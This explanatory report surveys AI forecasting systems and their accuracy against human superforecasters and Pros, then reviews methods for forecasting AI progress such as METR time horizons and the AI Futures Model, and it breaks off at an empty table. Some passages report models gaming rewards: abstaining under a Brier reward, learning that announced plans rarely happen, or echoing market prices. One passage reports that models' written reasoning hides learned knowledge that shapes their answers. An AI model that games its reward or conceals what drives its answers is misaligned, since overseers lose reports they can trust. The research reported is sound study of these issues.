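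Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, which were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, 5 to 11 points equals roughly six to twelve months of progress. These estimates may be too high, because they compare a plain bot with the five most successful ones, whose lead was probably partly luck.

The survey also can't show that any one habit caused a bot to do well, since a careful builder is likely to have several of them. The grades for search and for combining forecasts rest partly on the AIA Forecaster's own tests, so those tests aren't independent evidence for the grades. The hours builders reported had almost no correlation with their scores, and one bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up over units.

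An AI forecaster sometimes misreads a question or relies on old news and is almost certain of the wrong answer. Capping guards against this by pulling the most extreme forecasts back towards 50%. This does not contradict Platt scaling, which addresses a different problem. Under Metaculus' logarithmic scoring, going from 98% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.02 if the event happens and lowers it by 3.0 if it does not, so the change is worth making only if the forecaster is wrong less than about once in 160 such cases. BLF keeps the forecasts it submits between 2% and 98%.

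### Training on questions that have resolved

All the methods so far leave the language model itself unchanged, but developers can also train a model to forecast. A model learns from text up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. Developers can ask it to forecast later events whose outcomes they already know, and reward good forecasts. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and the training makes the kinds of answer that earned more reward more likely.

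Telling two forecasters apart by their accuracy takes many questions, because each question gives only one outcome. Suppose an event's true chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% will have a Brier score only 0.01 better, on average, than one who says 60%, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 unrelated questions of this kind before the average difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance.

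*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) made its questions from old news. One language model read about 248,000 articles and wrote up to three questions on each, with short answers such as a name or a place. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a date in July 2025. A second model threw out unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. Of about 745,000 candidates, 52,183 remained. Before rewriting, more than 40% of the questions the second model had selected contained the answer, and training on questions without these repairs made the model being trained worse at forecasting.

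The choice of reward also affected calibration and accuracy. The model had to name an answer and give the probability q that the answer was right. A reward for accuracy alone led to poor calibration, since the model was not penalized for overconfidence. The researchers also tried a version of the Brier score that gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of at most 0.01, and the model responded "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. Adding one point for every right answer raised that expected reward to 0.11. The "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without loss of calibration.

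Chandak and colleagues used this method on a small model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On 302 later questions, it had a better Brier score than an OpenAI model about fifteen times its size, although some larger models named the right answer more often. Its performance kept improving as they added training questions. Metaculus grades the evidence for this kind of training as moderate and notes that some of it comes from developers' private tests.

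This kind of training requires many questions that resolve quickly. The events have to happen after the model's cutoff and before training starts, which rules out most questions about the next decade. Chandak and colleagues gave their model news only up to a month before each question's resolution date, so it mostly learned to forecast about a month ahead. Developers also need new questions constantly, because a newer model may already have read about the events in an old set. Questions about AI that resolve this fast are relatively scarce.

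#### Writing and resolving questions automatically

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system that writes questions about future events. It started from 2,500 texts, including news articles and company revenue forecasts. Agents with web access turned these into 14,073 draft questions, and other agents checked whether each draft was clear, worth forecasting and possible to resolve. After the system removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

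In January 2026, three agents looked up the answer to each question, and a fourth model settled disagreements. An expert checked 100 of the results and found four mistakes. Three of the 100 questions had no valid answer and should have been cancelled, so the researchers estimate that about 96% of their questions were sound. On Metaculus, where people write the questions, about 8% are cancelled. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking the full set would have taken more than 300 hours.

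Sound questions can still be dull or repetitive. Outside forecasters accepted about three quarters of a sample of questions and rejected most of the rest as trivial. Many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always No. A model trained on such questions could earn a good score by learning this one pattern.

### Leakage

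Developers who don't want to wait for outcomes usually test an AI forecaster by backtesting, which means asking it about past events whose outcomes they already know. The test is fair only if the forecaster has no information about those outcomes. Any such information that reaches it through a search or the model's training is called leakage.

Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but a page with an old date may have new contents. Alur and colleagues asked a search engine for information about the fashion company Tapestry from no later than 21 July 2024, and got its share price from July 2025 because the page displayed live prices. A search also normally returns the current version of a Wikipedia article, which may contain information added after the cutoff date.

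BLF uses four defences to keep the forecaster from seeing information from after the forecast date. Its search engine filters pages by date, and a second model reads the results and removes any that mention later events. Its data tools stop at the forecast date, and the forecaster cannot open websites likely to show the answer. Another model audited the results that got through and flagged 1.5% of them. Because a forecaster reads many results, 18% of the questions that used web search had at least one flagged result. The filter also removed 577 results that the auditing model classified as harmless, so the forecaster had less information than it would have had at the time. Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines and used an archive of news saved month by month.

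Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results leaked information. Excluding every suspicious case barely changed its score. A different language model in the same system appeared to beat all the others, but the researchers found that 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

The model's memory is harder to deal with, since nobody can filter what it has already learned. Some researchers told the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling nine models to use only what was known before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before all the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the answers. Another 276 had resolved after all the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally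 well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. It worked best on business questions and worst on politics, probably because major political events appear so often in the training text.

The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about the last months of 2024, which fell before one model's cutoff and after the other's. The model that could have seen the answers scored 0.136 and the other scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

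The instruction fails because it changes what the model writes without removing what it has learned. What a model learned about an election is spread through its parameters, not stored by date, and can make the true result seem more plausible even when the model never mentions it. Reading the model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check whether that knowledge affected the forecast. Almost 99% of the reasoning from models trained to think at length did not mention later events, yet these models showed a larger gap than the others.

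Developers can avoid this problem by backtesting only on questions that resolved after the model's cutoff, though the newest models have the fewest such questions. The surest test is to ask the model about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

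## How accurate are AI forecasters, and how is that measured?

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best groups of human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence comes mainly from two ongoing contests, ForecastBench and Metaculus' FutureEval, which both use questions about events that haven't happened yet. No AI forecaster has clearly beaten the best human forecasters in either contest. There is a dispute about how much of the AI forecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench comes from market prices they can see.

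### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates. The other half are market questions, which come from Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the betting sites Manifold and Polymarket. Forecasters see each market question's price (or, for Metaculus, the crowd's combined forecast) as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. Market questions more often require judgement about events with no close precedent.

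AI forecasters join at different times and answer different questions, so their plain Brier scores are hard to compare. The organisers therefore subtract a measure of each question's difficulty. If f is the forecast, o the outcome and d the difficulty, then

adjusted score = (f − o)² − d

averaged over the questions, and lower is better. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains from the benchmark's code that for market questions in the main ranking, d is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market stood at 80%, a forecaster said 90%, and the event happened. The adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, and the minus sign means that the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them. In the institute's simulations, ranking forecasters by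 adjusted score gave a correlation of 0.91 with their true order, against 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

The human forecasts in the comparison are much older than the AI forecasts. On 21 July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions, and the benchmark uses their median forecast. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Today's AI forecasters have answered different questions from later rounds, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. For market questions, this means comparing how far the superforecasters beat the markets of 2024 with how far an AI beats the markets of 2026. The comparison is unfair to the AI if markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, since the same margin then takes more skill, and it is unfair to the superforecasters if markets have become less accurate.

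Dominus also checked whether differences in the mix of questions could distort the bridge. Forecasters improve on the market most when its price is near 50%, so any forecaster would look better on a set with more such questions. The superforecasters' set has a different mix, but correcting for it would only move their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The public leaderboard converts adjusted scores into an index from 0 to 100, where higher is better and always answering 50% earns about 50:

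index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the average difficulty of all the resolved questions, and it changes as more of them resolve. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in 2024, but their index on market questions still fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. Comparing an AI's August score with the superforecasters' April score therefore understates the AI's performance relative to theirs.

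### The July 2026 result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI forecasters had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The superforecasters still ranked first overall, followed by a system from the company Cassi AI. The institute calculated a p-value for the gap between the superforecasters and each AI system. This is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally accurate forecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before concluding that a difference is real.

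A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because a real difference may not show up in a small sample. Cassi's p-value is about what one would expect if it and the human forecasters were equally good. The other p-values, around 0.15, are also consistent with a modest human lead.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI forecaster had done before. In August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the superforecasters' score, whose 95% interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016.

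The case for AI is stronger on dataset questions. An AI forecaster first matched the superforecasters on these questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table that uses only dataset questions and adds entries about ten days after submission. The institute expected many of these entries to keep their lead. However, the 17 results aren't independent, because some teams entered several systems (the top three all came from one company, Torchcast) and every entry is compared with the same human score from 2024.

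The institute concluded that the results were "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. When Alexander wrote in mid-November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, the ForecastBench evidence he cited was still the July comparison.

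### Ten bots against ten Pro forecasters

FutureEval avoids an old baseline by having people and AI forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed, and ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions, a third of the total. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It then formed a team of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that no bot could make the team through luck on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

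On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × (ln b − ln h)

where b is the bot team's probability for the actual outcome and h is the human team's. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score about −15. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. The table shows the averages that Metaculus has published since 2024, with the summer result from Wilson.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
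|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

For the first year, the bots showed no sign of catching up with the Pros, even though their language models were improving. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' score was equivalent to giving the outcome a 57% chance when the Pros gave it 70%. By spring 2026, it was equivalent to 69% against 70%. The summer gap was smaller still (p = 0.935), but the change since spring could easily be due to chance. The summer result was also less precise, and is compatible with a true lead of five points for either team.

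In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but usually by a small margin, while several of the bots' wins were large. The bots did best on numeric questions, where they beat the Pros by 3.47 points, and worst on multiple-choice questions, where they trailed by 5.02. There were only 21 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice questions, so this pattern may not last.

Individual bots appear weaker than the bot team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every individual bot. In summer, four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Averaging seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros, presumably because the bots' mistakes differed more from one another. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2 or slightly better. Adding weak bots undoes this improvement, and in summer a team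 of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A single bot's forecasts are therefore likely to be somewhat worse than the bot team's near-tie with the Pros suggests, though luck can easily change where individuals rank.

### The Metaculus Cups

Metaculus also runs an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots forecast on new questions every week. The prizes total only $5,000, but many good forecasters take part. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the company Preseen finished third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, while the top person had 621. Bots held five of the top ten places.

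De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, but calls the Cup results more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Entrants choose how many questions to answer, and a bot can easily answer all of them, which makes some rankings misleading. A simple bot that Metaculus entered in the spring Cup came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked in the bottom half of that group. The top bots did much better, and their results are hard to dismiss because the people near the top were presumably also forecasting regularly.

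Alexander cites a 16 September article in *The Economist* about the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans. By July, a few top superforecasters had told Alexander that they were no longer confident of beating the bots. Metaculus (2026) opened the autumn Cup on 28 August, and it ends on 1 January 2027.

### Good Judgment's objections

Eight days after the July announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, published a reply titled *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the superforecasters' scores are two years old and that the 2024 exercise did not show them at their best, because they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters usually discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. The benchmark does use the median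 of 39 people's forecasts, so the human score still benefited from averaging.

Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions are too easy to answer by looking up data. The institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate data help a lot with these, whereas Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about new situations with little data. The superforecasters faced the same sort of questions, so the objection doesn't make the result wrong. But an AI forecaster could match them on ForecastBench and still do worse on the questions a foreign ministry would ask.

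Good Judgment says that in its work for clients it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters, but admits that the sample is small. It also pointed out that Metaculus' Pros had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every contest. That was true of the latest comparison published at the time, but it stopped being true within six weeks, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result on 2 September.

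Good Judgment cites as outside evidence a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The newspaper backtested an AI forecaster from November 2024 and compared it with the market and with superforecasters. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and below 90% for the AI.

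One such case proves very little. If the market probability was 93% and the cut happened, the market's Brier score was 0.005 and the superforecasters' was 0. A careless forecaster who always rounds up to 100% would also have scored 0. The market is also especially hard to beat on interest rate decisions, because so many professional investors bet on them.

Good Judgment expects the new superforecaster round to make the human comparison current again but not to fix its design. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people and AI forecasters can update their answers and decision makers propose the questions. FutureEval already has a new human comparison each season, but it uses Metaculus' questions.

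### Do AI forecasters beat the market, or copy it?

The institute had reported earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. A model could score well on market questions by repeating the price with small changes. Good Judgment complained that nobody had looked into this, and in August Dominus did, using 423,396 resolved forecasts.

Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Both counts are corrected for the number of forecasters tested, since a few out of hundreds would beat the market by luck. The two that came closest, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, were significantly better than the market before this correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively).

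Dominus defends treating the superforecasters and Cassi separately on the grounds that other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the beginning, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it had just come top on market questions, and the analysis then tested it on mostly the same questions, so any luck that helped it come top could be mistaken for skill.

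Dominus tested forecasters against the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflected ten more days of news than the price in the prompt. Its statement that no forecaster demonstrably beat "the price it was shown" therefore understates how hard the test was. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. Repeating the older price would earn an index of 70.93, and 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored above that, though some of them may have been lucky. The newer price is still a fair standard for an AI forecaster with web access, which can look up the current price.

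The benchmark's organisers also run simple models, without search, on the same questions with and without the price. The models score 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by simply repeating the price. These models had no access to news, so the results don't show that a system with a good scaffold depends as much on the price.

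It is hard to tell from the forecasts alone which of the better systems copy market prices. One of the top 30 entries gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time. But half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and if the price is 1%, a forecaster who hasn't seen it will often say 1% too. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

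A good score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would do on questions without a market, which are the ones people most need AI forecasters for. FutureEval is better evidence because its bots don't receive a price with each question, although they can search for markets on related subjects. Alur and colleagues' backtests also suggest that an AI forecaster with search can improve on a market price. Dominus recommends that ForecastBench's leaderboard show the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price, so readers can see what each system adds.

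### How much better could forecasts get?

If skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI forecasters will stop improving at about their current level. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", argue that much of the error in forecasts is irreducible. For example, an election can depend on events that no forecaster could have foreseen, however intelligent.

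In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves (2026) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting. He compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what this would mean for AI in general. They think people are near the limit in most fields, with chess and mathematics as exceptions. Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception, and that an AI that fails to beat people at it could still be far better than people at most other things.

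Reeves' view comes partly from a study he co-wrote in 2010, which found that prediction markets' typical errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports results, and about 6% smaller for box office takings. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Alexander, 2026) answers that sports are a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams equal. The 2010 study had already tested this objection by looking separately at American football games between strong and weak teams. The market's advantage in those games was still small, with a typical error of 13.0 points compared with 13.5 for a simple model.

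Alexander is not persuaded, because world events are easier to predict than sports. Good forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.13 in Brier score, compared with 0.04 for the sports in the study. This difference is a fair reason not to apply the sports figures to geopolitics. But the scores measure how much uncertainty good forecasters have already removed, which might be nearly all that anyone can remove.

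Alexander uses the size of earlier improvements to guess how much better AI forecasters could become. On his rough scale, an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56. If it improves by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65. A comparison with chess, where computers are now at least two or three pawns better than the best players, gives 85. When a good market gives a 50% chance to an event that then happens, forecasters scoring 56, 65 and 85 would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average.

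An average gain of 4 to 12 percentage points over many questions can reflect larger differences on individual questions. If a market says 50% on a thousand questions, a well-calibrated forecaster who says 64% on half of them and 36% on the rest will average 54% on the events that happen. A gain of 4 points would therefore let people separate many of the events the market puts at 50% into fairly likely and fairly unlikely ones. A gain of 12 points would let them separate these events into groups at about 74% and 26%.

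Alexander calls the figures napkin maths. They all assume that the next improvement will resemble an earlier one, which it won't if Reeves is right about the limit. There is more direct evidence of AI forecasters' own faults. De Neufville notes that they still can't read some web pages and sometimes misapply probability, and both problems should be fixable. Averaging several bots' forecasts also improves their score, so single bots must still be making avoidable errors. But this shows only that bots can get better, and they might improve only until they reach the same limit as the Pros.

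Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%, and expects the answer within a year or two. If the bots' lead over new teams of Pros grew, that would settle the question in his favour. The smallest of his three gains would be worth about 4 FutureEval points per question where the Pros say 50%, and less where the answer is nearly certain. The largest would be worth about 12. The margin of error for a single season has recently been about 4 to 6 points, so one season could be enough to detect the largest gain, but detecting the smallest would probably take several.

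Showing that Reeves is right would take longer. If the bots stay level with the Pros for several years while language models keep improving at other tasks, a limit becomes the most likely explanation. Even then, the bots might be stuck because they all read the same news and market prices, in which case better information could still help.

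## How do people forecast AI progress?

People forecast AI progress mainly by extending measured trends, building explicit models of how AI development works, surveying experts, and asking generalists who have forecast other subjects well. These forecasters may have to put a date on an event that has never happened, such as AI taking over all of a company's research. Their answers therefore depend much more on the method than answers to questions about the next few months, which an AI system can often answer by searching the news.

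### Extending a trend

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a series of past measurements, a curve that fits them and some reason to think the curve will continue. The forecast is either the measure's value on a future date or the date when it will reach a given value. For AI, the most popular measure is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

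METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

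where t is the person's time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is three hours and b is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 45-minute one, so its 80% time horizon is 45 minutes.

The three hours in a three-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times start without prior context, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever an employee does in three hours. Results also vary widely around the 50% success rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third of them and failed every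 time at another third.

If the horizon is h₀ now and doubles every d months, then after m months it will be

h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

Suppose the best model has a horizon of three hours in April 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 3 × 2² = 12 hours by December, eight months later. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach 3 × 2^(8/7), or about six and a half hours. The doubling times and the three-hour start are illustrative, and the best models' actual horizons were well above three hours by April.

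METR's own estimates of the doubling time depend on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The table applies all four figures to the same three-hour starting point.

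| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (illustrative) | 8 times | 12 hours |
| 7 months (illustrative) | 3.3 times | 6.6 hours |
| 196.5 days (METR, since 2019) | 3.6 times | 7.1 hours |
| About 3.6 months (November update, from Faisal) | 10 times | 14 hours |

The choice of doubling time matters more the further ahead one looks. By December 2027, the four-month figure gives 96 hours and the seven-month figure about 22. To find when the horizon will reach a target H, turn the formula around:

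m = d × log₂(H/h₀)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings above three hours. The horizon would reach that length around March 2028 if it doubled every four months, and around late summer 2029 if it doubled every seven. An error in the starting point would change these dates less. If the horizon in April were six hours, each date would be one doubling time earlier.

Choosing the doubling time takes judgement. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Using a shorter period reveals a change of pace sooner, but the estimate then rests on few models, and the change may have a temporary cause. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026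 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

Forecasters often start with the trend and then adjust it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, describes doing this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, these estimates already looked much too low.

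#### What the time horizon leaves out

The measurements have become less precise as models have improved, because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

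The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that would move a forecast date by about five months.

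A constant doubling time doesn't mean that AI is improving at a constant rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Changing the set of tasks can also distort the curve. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and the new tasks. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a chart that joined the two could show a speed-up caused by the change of tasks. METR's estimate for the full period hardly changed between versions, but an estimate based on a few recent models might.

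A larger difficulty is that most work is messier than METR's tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the METR trend with data from OpenAI and Google on research work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the trend implies a horizon 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons for real work grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or a 20-month delay if each doubling took four months. Naam argues that these horizons are growing more slowly, in which case the delay would lengthen.

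The November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A curve based mostly on tasks that a computer can mark can't show when AI will be able to run a research programme.

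### Building a model

A model is based on assumptions about what causes progress, rather than the assumption that a trend will continue. Its inputs include computing power, spending and the number of researchers. The modeller links them with equations and runs these forward, usually thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The output is a range of dates with probabilities.

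Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy was for several years the best-known model of this kind. Cotra wanted to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing this would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs something like 10²⁴ operations by age 30. Evolution took perhaps 10⁴¹ operations to produce the human brain. For other anchors, Cotra estimated how large an artificial network would have to be to match a brain and how much training it would need.

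Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one distribution for the computing power that transformative AI would require. The model assumed that better algorithms would reduce this amount each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would raise the amount a company could afford. Transformative AI would become affordable when the two amounts met. The median date was about 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years later. The anchors span 17 powers of ten, so the date depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. The method also treats computing power as the main obstacle and gives little idea of what AI will be able to do before that date.

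#### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project now has a model based on measurements of current AI rather than comparisons with the brain. In its three stages, AI first takes over coding, then acquires "research taste" (the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them), and finally speeds up its own development. The main quantity is effective compute, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms, and these raise effective compute further. A shortage of computing power for experiments can slow this loop.

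The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how far today's AI is from this milestone, the modellers first used METR's time horizon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), faster growth in the time horizon helped move Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. But nobody knows how long the time horizon must be for AI to replace an engineering team.

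Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. They prefer this measure, and illustrate it with a simple calculation that assumes the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, the Automated Coder needs U, and the excess doubles every d months, the wait is

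m = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and so a forecast of May 2028. The forecast depends heavily on u, today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. The formula gives May 2029 if u is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

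In August 2026, the three authors' overall medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. So people who use the same model and largely the same evidence can disagree by two years about the median and by decades about the slow scenarios.

#### The November 2026 update

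Less than three months later, the authors moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. The authors take this to mean that AI alone is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

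The update is mainly about a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. The authors define this as roughly the point when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Before the update, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would come before 2029. The table shows the dates from their separate methods.

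| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
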